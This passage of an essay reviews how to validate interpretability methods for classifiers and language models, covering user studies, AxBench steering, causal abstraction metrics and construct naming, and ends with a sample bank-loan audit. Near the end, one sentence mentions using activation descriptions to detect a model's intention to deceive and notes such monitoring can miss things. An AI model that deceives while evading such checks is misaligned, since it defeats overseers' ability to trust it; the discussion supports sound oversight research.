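| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the planted bias, but the gradient and SmoothGrad helped most with the leaves. A ranking from one task is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for another task.

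The reported tests compare each method only with no heatmap, so the asterisks do not show which methods differ from each other. SmoothGrad significantly helped people with the huskies and the gradient did not, but treating this as proof that SmoothGrad is more useful than the gradient would repeat the mistake that García‐Pérez describes.

Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured by deletion. They found at most a weak relationship, and the least useful methods were among the most faithful on this metric. They conclude that faithfulness metrics are poor predictors of usefulness. That conclusion is broader than the evidence, because the main analysis used one metric and only six methods per task. With six methods, even a correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.81 to 0.81. The result is a good reason not to assume that a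 high deletion score makes a method useful, but it can't rule out a strong relationship.

The researchers suspect that the heatmaps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image affected the classifier's output but not what it detected there. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart, so highlighting the background is informative, but highlighting an ear doesn't help much if the two kinds of fox have similar ears. Consistent with this, the methods were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more similar, as measured by a program that approximates human judgments. But the tasks also differed in their subjects and classifiers, so similarity may not be the only cause.

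### Deciding whether a classifier is right

Many people who use a classifier need to know when to overrule it, which is a different task from predicting its output. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier had labeled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others also saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. One kind of heatmap came from a program that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier.

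| Information besides the label and confidence | Correct judgments, everyday images | Correct judgments, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation, which finds the pixels that best preserve the label | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For everyday images, Grad-CAM did no better than a map with no information about this classifier. The similar photographs did best, and they also did better than Grad-CAM in a trial with 11 machine learning researchers (76.7% against 68.0%).

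The results for dogs depend on the mix of photographs. The table averages over equal numbers of correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and deliberately altered images. When Nguyen and colleagues excluded the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown similar photographs judged 82.9% of the dogs correctly. This was better than with any other aid, and slightly better than the 81.1% achieved without people by a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence. An external criterion, like an estimand, therefore needs a stated population.

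The study also checked whether automatic scores for heatmaps predict how well people do with them. The scores measured whether a heatmap's brightest point or area fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Across photographs, their correlations with people's accuracy ranged from only −0.12 to 0.22. Noise probably weakened these correlations somewhat, because the researchers guaranteed only two viewers for each combination of photograph and explanation.

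These are localization scores, so the result does not directly apply to faithfulness metrics such as deletion. Using localization scores also assumes that the classifier relies on the object. A correct heatmap of the classifier that relied on snow would highlight the area outside the box and score low.

### Systems with known mechanisms

People can predict a model's behavior well without knowing its internal steps. To test claims about those steps, researchers need a system whose mechanism they already know. A classic test applied neuroscientists' standard methods to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, and the methods failed to recover how it was organized.

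Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built a benchmark of ten simulated systems, each with an agreed correct explanation. They then altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. A good metric should accept the original explanation and reject the altered version. They tested more than 30 metrics, which fall into four families:

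- observational metrics, which compare outputs on ordinary inputs
- functional metrics, which compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs
- information-theoretic metrics, which check whether the system's internal states contain the information the explanation mentions
- causal metrics, which change internal values and check whether the effects match

Only causal metrics reliably separated correct explanations from incorrect ones, and only when they also changed the parts of the system that the explanation left out.

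A small example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose three neurons have values a, b and c, and a network returns a + b + c. On all the inputs tested, c is 0. The explanation "the output is a + b" fits every output on those inputs and predicts the effect of changing a or b. But if a researcher sets a to 2, b to 1 and c to 1, the network returns 4 and the explanation predicts 3. An auditor would want to know about this error if c could be nonzero for a new kind of applicant.

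Méloux and colleagues propose a metric called the causal abstraction error, which includes this step. It is the average difference, over many such changes, between what the system does and what the explanation predicts. It passed every test in the benchmark, sometimes with as few as 30 sampled changes. They developed it after seeing how the other metrics performed on these ten systems, so new systems would provide a stronger test.

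The benchmark also gives each metric the correct correspondence between parts of the system and parts of the explanation. In a language model, researchers have to find this correspondence themselves, and the alignment maps that fitted untrained networks show how easily that search can go wrong. So success on the benchmark is good evidence about how to grade a proposed explanation, but not about how to find one.

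### Detecting a concept and steering a model

An important practical test of a method for language models is whether people can use it to change the model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks. Detection tests whether a method can identify texts that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering tests whether using the method to change the model's activations makes the model bring the concept into its answers.

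The researchers used two Gemma models and sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers. Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For example, an answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

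In the table, the expected detection score from guessing is 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. DiffMean uses the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which the paper introduces, trains one direction for both tasks. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
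| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE item with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE item chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

DiffMean and the linear probe are nearly tied on detection, but DiffMean's steering score is more than twice as high. The two methods therefore fail the test of extrinsic convergent validity if steering is one of the criteria. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE item greatly improved detection without improving steering. Across the eight methods that use directions in the model's activations for both tasks, the detection and steering scores have a rank correlation of only 0.29.

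Suppressor variables may be one reason. Suppose one neuron's activation is c + d and another's is d, where c is the strength of the concept and d is something unrelated. A probe can read c exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding this direction to the activations raises c by 2 but also lowers d by 1. If d is the same on average with and without the concept, DiffMean finds the direction (1, 0) instead. Adding this direction raises only c, but reading along it gives c + d, so it detects the concept less accurately. The best direction for recognizing a concept can therefore differ from the best one for producing it.

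### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded to the low scores for SAEs in AxBench with *Steering LLMs?*, claiming in the title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They kept the AxBench scoring but changed several other things.

| Choice | AxBench | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | A language model's descriptions of SAE items | Tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange forums |
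| Items tested | A sample of labelled items | At most the 50 best matches between items and tags |
| SAE | One with more items active at a time | One with about ten items active at a time |
| Intervention | Adding the item's direction to the activations | Fixing the item's activation at a chosen value |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

Jørgensen and Hansen matched items with tags such as "baseball" by checking whether each item was active in much of the text of posts with that tag and in little of the text of other posts. They also dropped items that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output. On several forums, the remaining items steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better.

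The choice of items and labels probably explains most of the improvement. When the researchers tested 100 random items with their original labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the procedure alone does not produce high scores. Using a denser SAE or keeping the items that seemed unlikely to affect the output made little difference. The selected items steered better than random ones even with the original labels. Wu and colleagues had already warned that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' results.

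The comparisons with LoRA and DiffMean are weaker than they look because Jørgensen and Hansen took both methods' scores from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier and that LoRA and DiffMean might also have scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all SAE items, but Wu and colleagues say that they chose the strength separately for each concept.

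Much of the apparent contradiction between AxBench and the reply arises because they estimate different quantities. AxBench estimates how well a typical labelled item steers, and the reply estimates how well the best-matched items steer. The reply's result is enough to show that an SAE can contain useful units, but someone who has to steer a particular concept also needs to know how often the dictionary contains a good item for it.

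The ratings also introduce error. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the language model had given a concept rating of 0 to some answers that were about the right topic. In a small trial, students tended to give some higher ratings than the model, but there was no clear sign that the model favoured one steering method.

### Planted and natural faults

A common objection to planted faults is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. Colin and colleagues' results support this: three of the six methods significantly helped people with the planted bias in the husky task, but none helped with the natural confusion between foxes. A researcher who ran only the husky task would have overestimated how useful Grad-CAM is.

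Planted faults aren't always easy to find, though. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which none of the explanations tested helped people identify the features that biased a classifier trained on artificial data. The kind of fault seems to matter, and a bias that covers the whole background suits a method that highlights regions.

The bank could respond by planting several kinds of fault. One network might misuse a single input, another might react only to a combination of income and balances, and a third might rely on the order of the balances. If a method finds only the first kind, the bank knows that the method could miss the other two. The bank could also test methods on faults that customers' complaints reveal later, because nobody designed those to suit a method, but it can't be sure that it knows their full cause.

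A method that fails to reveal an obvious planted fault probably should not be trusted to find subtle ones of the same kind. Finding the planted fault is weaker evidence about the method, but it should count for more when whoever planted it did not know which methods would be tested.

### Useful methods that measure something else

Usefulness for one task also doesn't show that a method measures the construct in its name. The three similar photographs helped people judge a classifier's labels, but they don't measure any pixel's influence on the classifier. Prompting had the highest steering score in AxBench without identifying anything inside the model.

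A faithful explanation can also fail to help people. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a person. Similarly, an accurate score can fail in a user study because its heatmap is hard to read. Gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps differ in how noisy they look, so a difference in people's accuracy might come from the display.

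A researcher can separate the effect of a method's scores from the effect of their presentation by showing the same scores in several formats, such as a raw heatmap, a smoothed one and a list of the five most important regions. If people's accuracy changes with the format, the presentation accounts for that part of the difference. A researcher could also remove the human reader by having a computer program predict the network's response from the raw scores.

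The criterion also has to follow from the construct. If a method is meant to measure the effect of a small rise in income, its scores should predict how the network's output changes when the bank raises income slightly in the input. If they don't, that counts directly against the claim that the method measures this effect. A method could measure sensitivity correctly without showing people what a kit fox's ears look like, so failing to help people recognize foxes would not count against that claim.

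## Merging, renaming and retiring methods, and reporting them to auditors

A researcher who has compared two methods can reach one of five verdicts. Each verdict requires different evidence and has different consequences if it is wrong.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Cost of a wrong call |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | A proof that the formulas are equal, with the networks and software settings it covers | Auditors lose a measure that would have disagreed |
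| Treat as settings of one method | A shared rule that leaves a choice open | Reports omit the choice, and readers assume the wrong quantity |
| Rename | One name in use for several estimands, or a name that promises something the method does not estimate | Readers lose track of older results |
| Keep separate | Different estimands, and scores that differ by more than noise where they should | Auditors count one piece of evidence twice |
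| Retire for a stated use | Failure on the method's own target, or no gain over a cheaper method | People lose a tool that might have worked on an untested task |

A high correlation is not enough for a merger, because two methods that correlate at 0.9 can still predict an outside criterion very differently.

Counting the same evidence twice can make an auditor overconfident. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that the bank's network relies on income, and a method gives a positive result for 80% of networks that rely on it and 20% of those that don't. One positive result raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second positive result, from an independent and equally accurate method, raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second method is the same calculation under another name, the probability should stay at 80%.

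Wrongly merging two methods can do more damage than needlessly keeping them separate. In the network whose output levels off, someone who had merged gradient times input with Integrated Gradients could report a contribution of 0.034 when the true one was 0.993. Suppose a wrong merger does harm M, a needless separation does harm S, and the methods are the same with probability p. Merging then does less harm on average when p > M/(M + S). If M is nine times S, p has to exceed 0.9.

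Auditors can avoid much of this dilemma by keeping both names until someone proves that the methods are identical, while counting agreement between the methods as one piece of evidence until someone shows that their errors are independent.

### Verdicts on three pairs

Gradient times input and ε-LRP should merge only where the conditions of the proof hold, such as ReLU throughout the network and each neuron's bias counted in its total. "Gradient times input" is the better name because it states the formula. An auditor can check the conditions by running both programs on a few hundred inputs. Any difference larger than rounding error means a condition has failed. LRP-α1β0 always needs its full name because its scores may depend very little on the class being explained.

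The two kinds of Shapley value use the same rule and differ only in how they fill in absent inputs, so they are one method with two settings. Because the setting determines the estimand, it belongs in the name, as "marginal SHAP" or "conditional SHAP". Without that label, a lender accused of using neighbourhood as a proxy for race could truthfully report that race had a SHAP value of zero, without mentioning that the conditional value was not zero. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value reported without its setting an underdetermined quantity. For tabular data, they recommend the marginal version by default, with a discussion of the conditional one when inputs have a structural relationship. An auditor should choose the version based on the complaint, and ask for the conditional one if the complaint concerns a proxy.

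Synthesized images and natural examples should remain separate methods, because one shows the best image an optimizer can construct and the other shows the best image in a dataset. But synthesized images should no longer be the default for helping people predict how a unit responds to photographs. Natural examples worked better in one experiment and equally well in another, and mixing the two kinds brought no detectable gain. This recommendation does not cover other uses, such as studying a network without its training data or telling apart two features that always occur together in a dataset. It should change if adding synthesized images to a full set of natural ones improves people's predictions.

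### Why redundancy persisted in psychology

Psychologists have been able to reach verdicts like these since Campbell and Fiske published their matrix in 1959, but redundant measures have kept multiplying. Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *A Fragmented Field*, combined two American Psychological Association databases that track 30 years of research. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year and use most measures very few times. The field has also become more fragmented.

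In the psychology of work, the number of constructs has more than doubled since 2013. Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026) examine the causes in *Read my lips*. One cause is measurement error, which lowers correlations and can make a redundant construct look new.

Experts also draw distinctions that the people they study probably don't. Questionnaires on three styles of leadership ask whether a supervisor considers the ethical consequences of decisions, holds employees to high ethical standards, and sets an ethical example. Most employees may answer all three based on their general opinion of the supervisor.

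Incentives make the problem harder to correct. A paper that introduces a construct can collect thousands of citations, while showing that a construct is redundant may offend the colleagues who work on it. Bowling and colleagues give the example of research on workplace aggression, where researchers introduced incivility, abusive supervision, social undermining and ostracism as separate constructs between 1999 and 2008. Reviewers documented the overlap more than a decade ago, and factor analysis could help sort it out, but few researchers have tried.

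Some mergers have succeeded. Over some decades, the personality trait conscientiousness absorbed "will to achieve", "dependability", "prudence", "self-control" and several other constructs. According to Bowling and colleagues, it gained acceptance partly because it was found to predict performance in all kinds of jobs. A merged interpretability method may likewise need a practical success as well as a proof before people adopt it.

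Bowling and colleagues call for a moratorium on new constructs in their field. They want journals to require comparisons with existing constructs, full correction for measurement error and replication in several datasets. They also recommend studies run jointly by researchers who disagree about whether a construct is new. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* proposes requiring authors to show, in a separate sample, that a new measure is not redundant.

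This kind of rule would take less work to follow in interpretability. Someone proposing an attribution method could state its formula, name the closest existing method and give one input on which the two differ. That would rule out an exact duplicate in minutes, although it wouldn't show that the difference matters.

The incentives look similar, however. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Because the sample was so small, the model's accuracy is uncertain, at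 roughly 70 to 96%, but moderate error could not explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

### Detecting naming errors automatically

Hanfstingl and colleagues propose automatic detectors for both fallacies, though they acknowledge that nobody has built them yet. Researchers would first record each study's specifications, meaning its theory, methods, data and outcomes. If studies with the same specifications give different results, their shared name may cover two constructs. If studies with different specifications give results that are more similar than expected by chance, two names may refer to one construct. Experts would then examine plots of the suspicious cases and either divide the construct or agree on one term.

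Such detectors should be easier to build for interpretability, since anyone can rerun the methods on the same network. Two programs called ε-LRP that give different scores for the same input would be an immediate jingle candidate. But LIME also gives different scores when only its random seed changes, so the detector must account for each method's reliability. It also needs results from untrained networks, because two methods can agree for reasons unrelated to anything the network has learned.

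Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, searched for both fallacies with a language model. The model converted the questions and names of 459 personality scales into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings had similar vectors. For scales it had not seen in training, the similarities between vectors correlated at 0.63 with the correlations in people's answers.

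A pair of scales was a jingle candidate if their names were among the most similar 1% of pairs but their questions were among the least similar 80%. Jangle candidates showed the reverse pattern. The search found 340 jingle and 164 jangle candidates. In one jingle case, both scales were called "orderliness", but one asked about leaving a mess in a room and the other about disliking routine.

Wulff and Mata then grouped the scales by content and gave each group the existing label that fitted best. One version cut the labels from 277 to 68 and left 215 jingle and 13 jangle candidates. They describe this as 58% fewer fallacies, which fits a starting total of 540 given at one point in the paper, but the reduction from the 504 candidates listed above is 55%. Jangle candidates fell by 92% and jingle candidates by only 37%. Using fewer names mainly removes jangle, because a broad label can still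 cover quite different scales. Jingle is probably the more dangerous error for an auditor, so a shorter list of method names would be a poor measure of success.

Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to what a scale measures. *What are we really measuring?* argues that questions may group together because they share vocabulary, even if they measure different psychological processes. A language model applied to interpretability papers could easily get two of the pairs above backwards, because descriptions of ε-LRP and gradient times input share little vocabulary, while descriptions of the two kinds of SHAP share a lot. A literature search could suggest pairs to check, but the verdict should depend on the methods' formulas and their scores on a common set of test networks.

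Even a correct map of the constructs does not change the names people use. In *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, Wulff and Mata say that designing better concepts is fairly tractable, but getting people to use them is a harder social project. They also want language models to inform expert debate without replacing it, because decisions about which constructs to keep are rarely neutral.

### The case for keeping many methods

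Some psychologists, including Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, defend having a variety of measures. Bowling and colleagues accept part of this case. When a field is new, overlapping constructs help researchers find its boundaries. For example, the construct of abusive supervision led people to ask whether aggression from a supervisor has different effects than aggression from a colleague. *Beyond redundancy* adds that a field preoccupied with redundancy can mistake useful diversity for clutter.

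Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that continued experimentation might bring consensus in explainability, since methods came before theory in deep learning too. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, whereas explainability has no comparable signal. This reply is persuasive for methods that researchers grade only by conflicting faithfulness metrics. It is less persuasive where an external criterion exists, such as steering a language model, because researchers can then identify a better method before anyone has a theory of it.

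If the field kept only Integrated Gradients, researchers would have nothing independent to check it against. Most of the harm comes from giving one calculation several names or using one name for several quantities.

### Four proposals for interpretability

Practitioners have little help in choosing among the existing methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen of the 34 chose a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because it had rigorous research behind it. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, so the survey could understate these difficulties.

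Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that reviewers ask five things about a paper:

- whether it defines its goal precisely
- whether an experiment could refute its claims
- whether it tests faithfulness against a clear objective
- whether it names a real use
- whether it evaluates the method in that setting with the intended users

An author who had to answer these questions couldn't offer an attractive heatmap as proof, but the answers wouldn't include enough detail for someone else to reproduce a score.

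The ten-item checklist by Sarpong and Commey does record such details. It starts with the model and output, the features and how a chart displays them, and the reference. It then covers the rule for absent inputs, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms satisfied and the approximation error. It ends with a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

The example entry is for a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 inputs. The method is an exact version of marginal SHAP for decision trees, with 1,000 reference applicants. According to the entry, the scores changed greatly when the weights were randomized. The entry also includes a warning that income correlates at 0.71 with the debt-to-income ratio.

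The example also shows how a completed checklist can mislead. Its entry for approximation error describes the computation as exact, with no sampling error. That is true for the 1,000 reference applicants used, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different scores. Hwang and colleagues found that the choice of reference sample could change which feature ranked first. For the faithfulness item, authors can choose from several metrics, which can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. None of the ten items requires an external criterion or a statement of what a reader may conclude.

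Lin and Liu focus on causal claims about a model's internal parts. They want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. Authors would then number their assumptions, give a test or possible refutation for each core one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. For example, steering a model with an SAE latent shows that the latent affects behaviour, but not that the SAE divides the activations in the same way as the model. An author who also claims that the divisions match has to defend that claim separately.

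Lin and Liu offer suggestive evidence that papers need to state their assumptions. Eight of the ten papers they read used a good test score wholly or partly in place of such a statement. The other two were about how such tests fail. In the larger audit of 30 abstracts, two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Lin and Liu think this strengthens their case, since clear statements would be easy to recognize. It also means the coding scheme is unreliable, and journals would have to improve it before using it to judge submissions.

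Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, start from a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper found both partly correct but not comparable, because their experimental methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and would use these posts to develop guidelines. A related system would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone found that a popular program left the bias out of ε-LRP, auditors could use this system to identify every report that relied on ε-LRP being equal to gradient times input.

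The platform would need many volunteers, and the incentives that discourage replication in psychology could discourage them too. But it is the only one of the four proposals designed mainly to correct claims after publication. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour and want guidelines to be one consideration among many.

### A sample audit entry

An auditor can combine parts of these proposals in a single record. The entry below covers the bank's practice of citing low income as a reason for refusal when income is among the three inputs that most lowered an applicant's score. Its numbers are invented.

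| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Income's contribution to the loan score of each refused applicant, before the cut-off, compared with last year's applicants; a claim about the model |
| Population | 500 refused applicants, chosen at random from last year's refusals |
| Settings | Marginal SHAP; 26 separate inputs; 1,000 reference applicants; 2,000 random orders; network and software versions recorded |
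| Reliability | Two runs with new reference applicants and new orders: income's contributions correlated at 0.96; the runs agreed for 470 of the 500 on whether income was a top-three reason |
| Null result | Income was a top-three reason for 300 applicants; in 100 copies of the network with random weights, for 58 on average and 210 at most |
| Second method | Integrated Gradients, averaged over a separate sample of 1,000 reference applicants: income's contributions correlated at 0.91 with those from SHAP |
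| External criterion | For the 300 applicants, entering last year's average income raised the score in 288 cases and changed the decision in 63 |
| Permitted conclusion | "For most refused applicants whose letter gives low income as a reason, the income on file lowered the network's score compared with last year's applicants." |
| Conclusions not supported | That a higher income would have led to a loan; that people with low incomes repay less reliably; that a retrained network would behave the same way |

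Each row limits the conclusion. Even with a correlation as high as 0.96, the reason given in the letter would depend on which random samples the software drew for 30 of the 500 applicants. The bank should rerun those cases with more samples before sending a letter. If the correlation were only 0.5, the entry could still support a statement about the average refused applicant, because random errors largely cancel over 500 people, but not individual letters.

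The null result shows that income was more prominent with the network's trained weights than with random ones. None of the 100 copies reached 300, so the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. This row wouldn't reveal whether a method exaggerates income's importance in trained networks, which is one reason to include a second method. Integrated Gradients uses slopes and SHAP uses sampled replacements, so they are unlikely to have the same numerical errors. They also divide credit for combined effects differently, so the auditor should not expect perfect agreement.

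The external criterion restricts the wording most. Raising income to the average changed only 63 of the 300 decisions, or 21%, so a letter that said "you were refused because of your income" would mislead most of its readers. In 12 of the 300 cases, the score did not rise at all, and the bank should examine these individually. For these applicants, income may matter only in combination with other inputs.

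For a claim about an internal component, the auditor would add Lin and Liu's numbered assumptions. For instance, an entry for a patched layer would state that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway and describe the experiment that tested this.

If the evidence is a verbal description of a model's activations, the entry should permit only a narrow conclusion. If the description mentions an intention to deceive, an investigator has a reason to examine the conversation and test the model further. But a description that mentions nothing suspicious does not show that the model is safe, because descriptions can omit information in the activations, as they did in Denamganaï's experiments.

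### Who chooses the method

A complete entry can still mislead if the bank chose the method after seeing the results. Suppose the bank wants income to look unimportant, and each combination of method and settings has a 10% chance of doing this. If the bank tries ten independent combinations, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Real methods are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the bank could also deliberately pick settings that favor the result it wants. In the network that multiplied income by repayment record, using a reference applicant with the same income as the applicant being explained reduced income's attribution to zero.

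Elangovan and Ting, who warn of such selective reporting in medical AI, ask that regulatory submissions name the attribution method. Naming it would help a regulator interpret the result, but it wouldn't reveal which methods the developer tried and discarded.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, draws the stronger conclusion that post-hoc methods cannot achieve the aims of laws that require explanations. The paper argues that the person giving a legally required explanation and the person receiving it usually have opposing interests. Because many different explanations of a decision are defensible, the provider can choose a convenient one.

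This objection is strongest when the audited company controls every choice. It is somewhat weaker if the auditor fixes the estimand, method and settings in advance and then runs the analysis. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* similarly recommends that psychologists register their scoring decisions as computer code before a study. The auditor could also require a log of every explanation the bank has run on the network.

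These precautions require access to the network. An auditor who can only submit applications and read the scores can use occlusion, LIME or sampled Shapley values, but cannot calculate exact gradients or patch a layer. The auditor also needs proof that the network being tested is the one the bank uses to make decisions. Even then, someone has to decide whether an applicant's complaint calls for a marginal or a conditional score. That depends on what the applicant is entitled to know, which a regulator is better placed to judge than the bank.

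### What laws and standards ask for

Current rules mostly leave these choices open. This is true of the US requirement that lenders give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and of the European Union's AI Act, which classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. Neither article specifies an attribution method, a reference input or a minimum reliability.

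A bank could therefore try to satisfy Article 86 with either kind of SHAP value. A regulator could remove much of this ambiguity without prescribing an algorithm. It could require the bank to state the comparison behind each reason and show that the reason stays the same when the analysis is repeated.

Elangovan and Ting report that the US Food and Drug Administration asks in its guidance for explainability in proportion to clinical risk, but offers no way to resolve disagreements between attribution methods. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes the objectives that different groups may have for explanations and the approaches that can meet them. This can help an auditor formulate the question, but the auditor still has to decide what evidence is needed to answer it.
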